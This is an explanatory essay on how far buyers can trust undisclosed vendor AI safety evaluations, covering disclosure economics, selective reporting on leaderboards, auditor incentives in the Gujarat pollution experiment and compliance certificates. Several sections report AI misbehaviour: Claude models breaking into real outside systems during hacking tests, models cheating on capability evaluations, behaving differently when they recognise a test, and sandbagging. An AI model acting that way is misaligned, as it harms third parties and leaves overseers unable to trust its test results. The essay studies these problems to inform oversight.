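# Trust in Undisclosed Vendor Safety Evaluations of AI Systems

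## What an undisclosed safety evaluation is and what relying on one requires

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause a given harm or fails to prevent it. Vendors, the companies that develop and sell AI systems, run many of these evaluations themselves and decide how much to publish. An evaluation is undisclosed when its methods, data or results are entirely or mostly unavailable to the public. Buyers, regulators and insurers often act on undisclosed evaluations because few of them could run their own. Anyone who does so is a relying party.

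Suppose a bank is deciding in September 2026 whether to give its staff Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose language model from the American company Anthropic. The bank wants to know whether an attacker could jailbreak the model, which means getting around its safeguards with a cleverly worded request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The bank took no part in the search and cannot tell from that statement alone how many attempts Anthropic made. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 30 failures in a row would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of nearly 10%, while 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so even these limits are probably too low. Anthropic does mention outside testing by METR, a non-profit that assesses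 AI models for dangerous abilities, but that testing supports a different finding, about the model's capacity to automate AI research, so the bank has only Anthropic's word on jailbreaks.

### Degrees of disclosure

Full publication means the vendor releases the test questions or tasks, the scoring rules, the settings and all the results, so that a competent outsider could rerun the test. A summary gives conclusions and selected figures. System cards are largely summaries, and the work of outside testers can reach the public the same way. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed it off.

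In a redacted report, the vendor publishes its argument but removes confidential passages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the company's case about the dangers of its models, includes a section on the scope of its redactions. This is useful because redactions weaken an argument less when readers know how much was removed and what kind of material it was.

When a vendor shares evidence under a confidentiality agreement, the public learns at most what someone else thinks of it. Privately shared evidence played a small part in METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities from them. The results looked consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and Anthropic then supplied a little more evidence that suggested this reading was right. Outsiders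 know that the extra evidence exists and that METR thought it supported this reading, but they have to trust METR for the rest.

Sharing results only with a regulator or another government body narrows the audience further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, tests models before their release. 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that one recent AISI study included a model under the code name DERWENT without naming its developer. The government knows whose model it is, but a buyer who reads the result cannot connect it to any product. In the most extreme case, the vendor discloses nothing, and outsiders may not even know whether a test took place.

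These arrangements cannot be ranked simply. A large customer with a confidentiality agreement may see far more than readers of a long public report, and a regulator may see everything but be unable to share it.

### What a relying party needs to know

Whatever the form of disclosure, a relying party has to be able to answer four questions. The simplest is whether the vendor ran the test as described. Even honest vendors can get this wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anyone who relied on the written description of those tests would have relied on a false one, as Anthropic itself did for a while.

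Anyone relying on an undisclosed evaluation also needs to know whether the reported results fairly represent all the results the vendor obtained. Suppose an unsafe system has a one-in-ten chance of passing a given test by luck. A vendor that runs 20 such independent tests has an 88% chance of at least one pass. If it publishes only the passes, readers will get a false impression of the system's safety even though every published figure is accurate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company "softened or withheld" negative findings.

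Results can also be incomplete without any selection. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic noticed them only in August, because it was assembling records to share with METR, an outside reader. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

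A relying party also needs to know whether the test measures the harm that matters in use. Evaluators can seldom test for a catastrophe directly, so they set proxy tasks, such as questions about laboratory procedure in place of actual weapon-making. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true before a poor score on such tasks counts as evidence of safety:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm.
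- A system that fails the proxy task could not succeed at the dangerous one by some other path.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities, with no better prompt or tool left untried.

They argue that evaluators can sometimes defend these assumptions when the concern is misuse by people, because human attackers are well understood, but that nobody can yet defend them properly for AI systems acting on their own. Evaluations can also overstate a model's abilities, since a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating by models in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

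Finally, a buyer needs to establish whether the tested version is the one on sale. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted customers. The company ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, so a buyer of Fable 5.1 has to work out which findings apply to it. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 and concern an early snapshot, while the summary came out on 9 November. Products also change after release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends testing again after significant changes, including the addition of tools such as web search, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

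### Verification, audit, external validation and replication

Outsiders can check a vendor's evaluation in several ways, and people often use the names for these interchangeably. Verification tests a particular claim against evidence such as logs, code or raw output. An audit is broader. Brundage and colleagues define it as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. In external validation, outsiders run a new test on data that the vendor did not choose. Replication repeats the vendor's method to see whether it gives the same result.

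| | Did the vendor run the test as described? | Are the reported results representative? | Does the test measure the harm that matters? | Is the tested version the one sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Yes | Only with a complete record of runs | No | Yes, with release records |
| Audit | Yes, if auditors see more than documents | Yes, with deep enough access | Partly | Yes, on the date of the audit |
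| External validation | No | Indirectly | Yes, if the data resemble real use | Yes, if outsiders test the product on sale |
| Replication | Largely | No | No | Only if the vendor supplies that version |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, noted in an August 2025 report on third-party assessments that replication often exposes coding errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. Outside evaluators may need a nearly identical model, the original prompts and the scoring rules, and vendors may refuse to share some of these to protect intellectual property. Even a perfect replication has the faults of the original method, so repeating a biology quiz does not help if the quiz is a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon.

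Design review is a normal part of an audit, and an expert reviewing the quiz's design might catch that problem. But the Forum concedes that a methodology review on paper cannot catch errors that arise only when the test runs, and that the system in operation may differ from the design described in the documents. How much an audit can establish therefore depends on what the auditors were allowed to see, which is why Brundage and colleagues want every audit to have a stated level of assurance.

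External validation is the best way to predict what will happen to a buyer, but it is the weakest way to judge the vendor's conduct, because a worse result than the vendor's may reflect either selective reporting or harder test data. External validation also takes time. AISI allowed one to two weeks for light, automated testing with a report, and several weeks for its most thorough testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time with models before release. In 2024, AISI considered the science too young for independent tests to certify any system as safe.

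### When the model recognises the test

Models can recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour as a result, which weakens published and unpublished evaluations alike. AISI and others call this evaluation awareness. On 2 December 2026, AISI presented its latest evidence on how hard models are to oversee in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and in a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. 凤凰网科技 reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

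A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses this figure and complains that the system card offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, behaviour shifted. A small experiment suggests that the shift can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When an added line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls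 it tentative. If the result holds up, a vendor could run an honest test, publish every transcript and still understate the problem several times over, and replicating the test would reproduce the error.

### Why vendors keep evaluations secret

Vendors have reasons to keep an evaluation secret besides the commercial incentive to hide a bad result. Publishing it may expose trade secrets, such as how the company trains its models or builds its safeguards. It may also help someone do harm, for example by revealing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. A company may also owe confidentiality to its users or partners, and a frank account of a failure may become evidence in a lawsuit.

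The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, presents much of the industry's case for withholding evaluation details. It accepts that openness about data, methods and analysis makes an evaluation easier to reproduce and judge. But it warns that disclosure can create information hazards and spoil tests, that some kinds of information are legally protected, and that developers with bad intentions may tune their models to a test they can read. It proposes publishing some of the prompts or data and keeping the rest hidden, so that experts could judge whether the questions are sensible. If the vendor also reported separate scores for the two portions, a much better score on the public one would suggest that the model had memorised it. Partial publication would not show that the vendor ran the hidden portion as described or reported all of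 its runs.

Most of these reasons are much stronger for withholding methods than for withholding results. Fear of spoiling a test justifies hiding the questions, but not the overall score or the number of runs, because a model can't learn the answers from those. Trade secrecy may cover a safeguard's design but seldom covers how often it failed. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a working attack but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that testers found three serious ones, although a vendor can fairly ask for time to fix a weakness before announcing it. Legal exposure, however, does apply to results. If the concern is a duty to other people, removing names and identifying details will usually satisfy it. If the concern is being sued, it applies most strongly to the worst findings, which a relying party most needs.

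## Why companies withhold test results, and what silence tells a buyer

A buyer can learn something even from a vendor that publishes no test results, because vendors with good results have a reason to show them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under ideal conditions this incentive leads almost every seller to disclose. AI safety testing departs from those conditions in several ways, and what a buyer should infer from silence depends on which departure applies.

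### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether the law has to force sellers to describe their products or whether a ban on lying is enough. In his example, buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the label blank or print something vague but true, such as "at least six apples". A buyer who reads that label should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. The seller foresees this and so prints the true number.

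The same thing happens when many vendors compete. Suppose AI products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, every vendor knows its own score, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If no vendor published its score, buyers would expect 50 and pay 50, so vendors above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent vendors would then average 25, and those between 25 and 50 would publish too. The average of the remainder would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a vendor at zero had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

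Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. Because he can always disclose everything, he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the truth. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. The salesman's report therefore always reveals whatever matters to the buyer.

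This argument works only if disclosure is free, buyers can check what a vendor discloses, and they know the vendor has a result and assume the worst when they don't see it. Milgrom himself pointed out that his version is extreme because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Hardly any buyer of an AI system can do that. An auditor might do it for them, but an auditor whom the vendor pays has a reason to be lenient.

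### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) supposed that every seller who discloses bears a fixed cost. Let the cost be 10 in the example above, and let *t* be the score at which a vendor is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. Vendors between 0 and *t* stay silent, so buyers expect a silent vendor to score *t*/2 and pay that much. A vendor at *t* that publishes receives *t* and pays 10. Indifference therefore requires

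*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

A vendor with a score of 19 would net 9 by publishing and 10 by staying silent. A fifth of all vendors stay silent, and buyers correctly expect their scores to average 10. In this example, the threshold for publishing is always twice the cost of publishing, so at a cost of 50 nobody would publish. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later finding of Verrecchia's that sellers disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. AI safety tests are often noisy, which by this logic should make silence more common.

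For a vendor of AI systems, the drawbacks of disclosing test results are mainly the risks discussed earlier, such as helping attackers or exposing trade secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers may hesitate to disclose stress tests that point to weak safeguards. The drawbacks therefore differ between vendors and may be greatest for those with the worst results, but buyers mostly cannot see them.

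*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models sellers who each know their own disclosure cost, while buyers can only guess at it. To extend the example, suppose disclosure is free for half the vendors and costs the other half 20, so the average cost is still 10. By the paper's central equation, buyers should now pay about 14 for a silent vendor's product. Vendors with no cost publish any score above 14, while those with the high cost publish only scores above 34. A product that scores 30 may therefore have no published results while one that scores 15 has a full report. Products with undisclosed results are still less safe on average, but a buyer who always prefers the vendor that publishes will sometimes pick the less safe product.

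Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can still occur when disclosing is moderately costly, provided extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Buyers would then value a silent seller so little that disclosing is worth the cost. This could apply to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, but only if buyers would bear enough of the damage to care.

### When there may be no result to disclose

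Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that buyers know the seller has information. Suppose disclosure is free again, but only half of the vendors have run a test, and those that haven't cannot prove it. Take 200 vendors. The 100 without a test are silent because they have nothing to publish, and their products average 50. Of the 100 with a test, those scoring below *t* stay silent too. There are *t* of them, and they average *t*/2. A buyer who cannot tell the groups apart expects the average of all the silent vendors, and a tested vendor at the threshold is indifferent when that average equals its own score:

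(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*) = *t*.

This simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is about 41.4. Any vendor whose test result is below 41 does better by passing as untested. About 29% of silent vendors are hiding a result, and those results average only 21. A buyer who pays 41 for a silent vendor's product pays a fair price on average, but for products with hidden results, that is about twice what they are worth on average. If publishing also costs 10, the threshold rises to about 52, and more than half of the tested vendors stay silent.

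Buyers are in this position when a model is released without a system card, because they cannot tell whether the vendor ran no tests or disliked the results. In the example, requiring vendors to state truthfully whether they had run a test would be enough to restart the unravelling, even if they didn't have to publish scores, because buyers would know which vendors were withholding results. Real vendors, however, choose whether to test, and one that expects a bad result may decide not to. Disclosure rules can also change that decision.

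### Whether people think the worst of silence

All of these calculations assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway. Both sides also reported their beliefs. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about information they hadn't been shown.

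The senders withheld bad news because they correctly expected to get away with it. A variant of the running example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose disclosure is free and every vendor has run a test, but half of the buyers take silence at face value and expect a score of 50, while the other half reason correctly. If a vendor's revenue depends on the average of the two estimates, every vendor scoring below 33 stays silent.

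The need for feedback is discouraging for safety in particular, because a buyer of AI systems makes few purchases and the harms may be rare or slow to come to light. Someone who buys a disappointing product every week, by contrast, soon learns what a blank label means. Professional buyers may well be more suspicious than participants in an experiment, but they too would need some way to learn that suspicion.

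### Publishing the best of several results

Selective reporting lies between silence and full disclosure, and it can inflate a score as well as produce a lucky pass. Suppose a vendor tests a system in ten equally valid ways, and chance scatters the scores around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of the ten scores will be close to the true value. If the vendor reports only the highest, that score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 7.7 points, too high. The inflation is 2.8 points with two tests and 12.5 with 100, so most of it comes from the first few tests.

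A buyer who knows that a company ran ten tests can allow for its reporting only the best results. In Milgrom's analysis, the buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's results, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This works only if the buyer knows how many results there are. With AI evaluations, the buyer usually can't verify that number. Milgrom suggested studying this case but left it to others.

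*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some AI providers tested several unreleased variants at once, under cover names, on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of language models. They did not have to publish all the scores. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model's score is calculated from these votes and the strength of its opponents. The study used records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March, while academic laboratories had none.

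To find out what a provider could gain, the team entered the same model on the site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also ran a simulation but reported its results inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

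Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It objected that the size of the simulated gain follows from a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. Even so, it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every provider may test several variants. If a provider had tested more than ten in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes.

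Arena is probably right that the simulation exaggerates the gain. Its point about margins of error is weaker. Two copies of one model differ only by chance, but a provider that keeps the higher score still benefits from that difference. Using a benchmark to choose the best of several variants that really do differ is legitimate, as Arena says, provided that customers get the chosen variant. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that they do. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

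It is harder to say how common such selection is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of it by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models should look more capable on the first group if developers were tuning their models to those benchmarks or reporting only flattering ones. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of this. But the division into two groups is coarse, and the comparison could easily miss a vendor that ran one benchmark several times and reported only the best run.

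### From leaderboards to safety tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* concerns how much users like a model's answers, and it contains no evidence that any company has picked among its safety results. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, although the direction may change. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score suits the company, and the lowest of ten runs in the example would be 7.7 points below the true score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that a developer may deliberately understate a model's abilities to avoid safety regulation, which is known as sandbagging.

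Arena's main defence does not apply to system cards. Votes keep arriving after a model's release and gradually correct a lucky score, but a figure in a system card stays the same unless somebody repeats the test. Selection can also do more damage when a vendor claims that testers found no serious flaw, because omitting the only successful attack turns a failed test into a clean record, whereas omitting one run out of ten usually shifts an average by a point or two.

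Vendors also have different incentives when they report safety results. A high place on a leaderboard is good advertising, but few customers choose a model for its score on a biology test. A vendor has most to gain from choosing among safety results when the true value is near a limit that would require it to delay a release or add safeguards. Buyers should therefore be most careful with results that narrowly avoid those requirements.

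### A formal model of AI safety warnings

In the models so far, the buyer is the audience, but AI companies also have to consider what their competitors will learn. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. The laboratory can say nothing, or it can publish a warning, which lets defenders take precautions such as patching vulnerable software. The warning proves only that the hazard exists. But hazards turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. That would raise the risk of an accident that harms both companies. It would also hurt an advanced laboratory more than others, because it has a lead to lose.

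Advanced laboratories therefore withhold their findings more often. In Ding's numerical example, a laboratory has a 20% chance of finding a hazard, and 70% of the laboratories that find one are advanced. A rival gains from speeding up after a warning only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory that issued it is advanced. If the rival always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that it would no longer gain from doing so. In equilibrium, with a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a hazard publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

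In this example silence is hardly reassuring, because it lowers the chance that a laboratory has found a hazard only from 20% to about 16%. Silent laboratories that have found a hazard are also more likely to be advanced than those that issue warnings, so the buyer cannot assume that silence comes from the weakest companies, as they could in the apple example.

Paying laboratories to report helps only up to a point. A larger reward produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one. In the example, a small subsidy roughly doubles the reduction in accident risk that voluntary warnings achieve, while a large one makes the world more dangerous than if there were no warnings. Ding proves that without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk, because a laboratory that shares in the damage would not otherwise accept the drawbacks of warning.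 A confidential channel works better than a larger subsidy. When laboratories can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders, the share of public warnings that provoke the rival falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

Ding chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Ding also assumes that every warning is true and reveals nothing directly about the system's capabilities. The paper's opening case does not fit these assumptions well. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, it also published summaries of the system's benchmark results, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding's model also leaves out buyers, who would learn nothing from a confidential channel to defenders. To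 detect selective silence, Ding proposes that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential logs of every evaluation, which it could compare with the warnings laboratories publish.

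## The Gujarat experiment: auditors paid by the companies they audit

In most industries, companies choose and pay the auditors who check their unpublished results, and an auditor who reports too much bad news may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this arrangement distorted pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, and tested whether a different arrangement would make them more accurate.

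### How the audits normally worked

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The plant hired and paid the firm. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

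Even so, regulators, auditors and plant owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. At such low prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a reformed system with four new features:

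- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

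The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### False reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the back-checks found that the true figure was 56%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a narrow pass attracts less attention from the regulator than a wide one. Similar bunching just below the thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities would be a warning sign, but outsiders would need results from many systems to notice it.

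The reform cut the gap between reported and actual compliance from 29 percentage points to about 5. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

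The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them. Likewise, an AI auditor's correct report that a vendor's safeguards are weak would improve nothing if buyers and regulators ignored it.

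### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, the central pool or the back-checks would have achieved alone.

The bonus began a year later, which offers a clue to its separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, which suggests that auditors became more truthful. This evidence is weaker than the main result because every plant in the group got the new pay scheme at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that the back-checks also had their own effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system,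 perhaps because they realised checks could happen there too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Without checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business despite the checks. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of the measurements would still have a reason to skip them. This argument is not an experimental result, but it should make people cautious about proposals that copy only one part, such as a payment pool.

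### Who should pay and choose AI evaluators

Organisations that assess AI systems get most of their money from philanthropy and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues worry that if these organisations compete for contracts from the companies they assess, they will approve systems without real scrutiny. Other possible sources of money they list are insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

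They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it wants an accurate assessment, but only of losses it would have to cover. A company that insures hospitals against faulty medical advice from an AI model has little reason to find out whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, and no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes. A levy or a regulator's pool could fund tests for harms that nobody insures.

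None of these funding sources determines who chooses the evaluator. A vendor that still makes the choice can pick the most lenient evaluator, even if a pool pays. Having a third body assign evaluators, as in Gujarat, would prevent that. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder remedy, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a non-profit to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It could organise back-checks like those in Gujarat.

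The Gujarat system would be hard to copy, partly because there are few qualified AI evaluators. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms doing much the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to assess the most advanced AI systems, and many concentrate on one kind of risk. Apollo Research mainly studies deception by AI models, and SecureBio studies biological risks. Random assignment achieves little if only one or two organisations can do a particular test. Scarcity may help an evaluator resist pressure, since a company would struggle to replace it. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have stronger reasons to protect their reputations when there are few of them, but they think recent American experience shows that this is not enough without a regulator watching. They also suggest longer assignments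 where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies.

AI evaluators also lack an agreed way to measure safety. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges sampled at the same points as the auditors, used the same methods, and compared the results with a numerical limit. AI evaluators differ in which threats they consider and how they score tests, and often nobody has written down what counts as a pass. A second evaluator may therefore get a different result only because it used a different prompt, and a bonus for matching results could reward evaluators for keeping to a shared method even if it is flawed. Back-checks should be easier for AI in one respect, because a second evaluator can repeat a test on exactly the same version of a model if the vendor keeps it available, while a factory's emissions change from week to week.

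Getting evaluators access to models may be the hardest problem. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year, some because they had shut or said the rule did not apply to them. AI developers mostly take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have a large say in the terms. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator may soften its conclusions to keep its access to future models. Pooled funding would not remove that pressure. METR took no payment for testing Claude Mythos 5.2, but it still needs Anthropic's cooperation to test the next model, and it has acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies. An assigning body would therefore need the power to demand access for evaluators as well as the money to pay them.

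### What a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Most business customers never receive a report from a specialist AI evaluator. They are more likely to receive a SOC 2 report or a certificate under an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over its systems and customer data. The report always covers security, and the company can add subjects such as privacy or availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The auditor might check, for example, whether the company promptly cancelled the accounts of employees who had left. Companies generally show these reports to customers only under a confidentiality agreement.

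ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. They include having an AI policy, giving named people responsibility for it, and following a procedure to assess and reduce the risks of the organisation's AI systems. A certificate means that an outside certification body found that the organisation's management system met the standard, within a stated scope. The standard sets no pass mark for how a model behaves, and the certificate contains no test scores.

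Neither document is the result of a safety test. A SOC 2 report will not help a bank find out how often a jailbreak succeeds against a model, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows at most that the vendor has a procedure for considering such risks. A vendor could hold both legitimately and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak. Brundage and colleagues note that ordinary security audits are well established, but outside checks on dangers specific to AI, such as attacks that manipulate a model, are much less developed.

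Both documents also come from auditors the vendor chooses and pays. Duflo and colleagues list certification under ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, among the markets with the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat audits.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies get through security and privacy audits. In March 2026 a former customer, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused it of fraud. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and that it wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review, which the audit firms then signed. The accusations mainly concern SOC 2 reports and do not involve AI safety tests.

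Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it issues no reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It describes the minutes as templates for customers to edit. But by its own account, customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. That need not be improper, because a company normally supplies the description of its own systems in a SOC 2 report, but the draft should not yet contain the auditor's findings.

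In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers and said the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. He did not admit fraud, but he conceded that some audit firms in Delve's network did not meet those standards. He said Delve was dropping those firms, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. He also blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign, and called some of the claims fabricated.

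MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, covered the dispute in April in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The article reports the accusations and the denial, and adds that Delve had disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. It does not establish whether the accusations are true.

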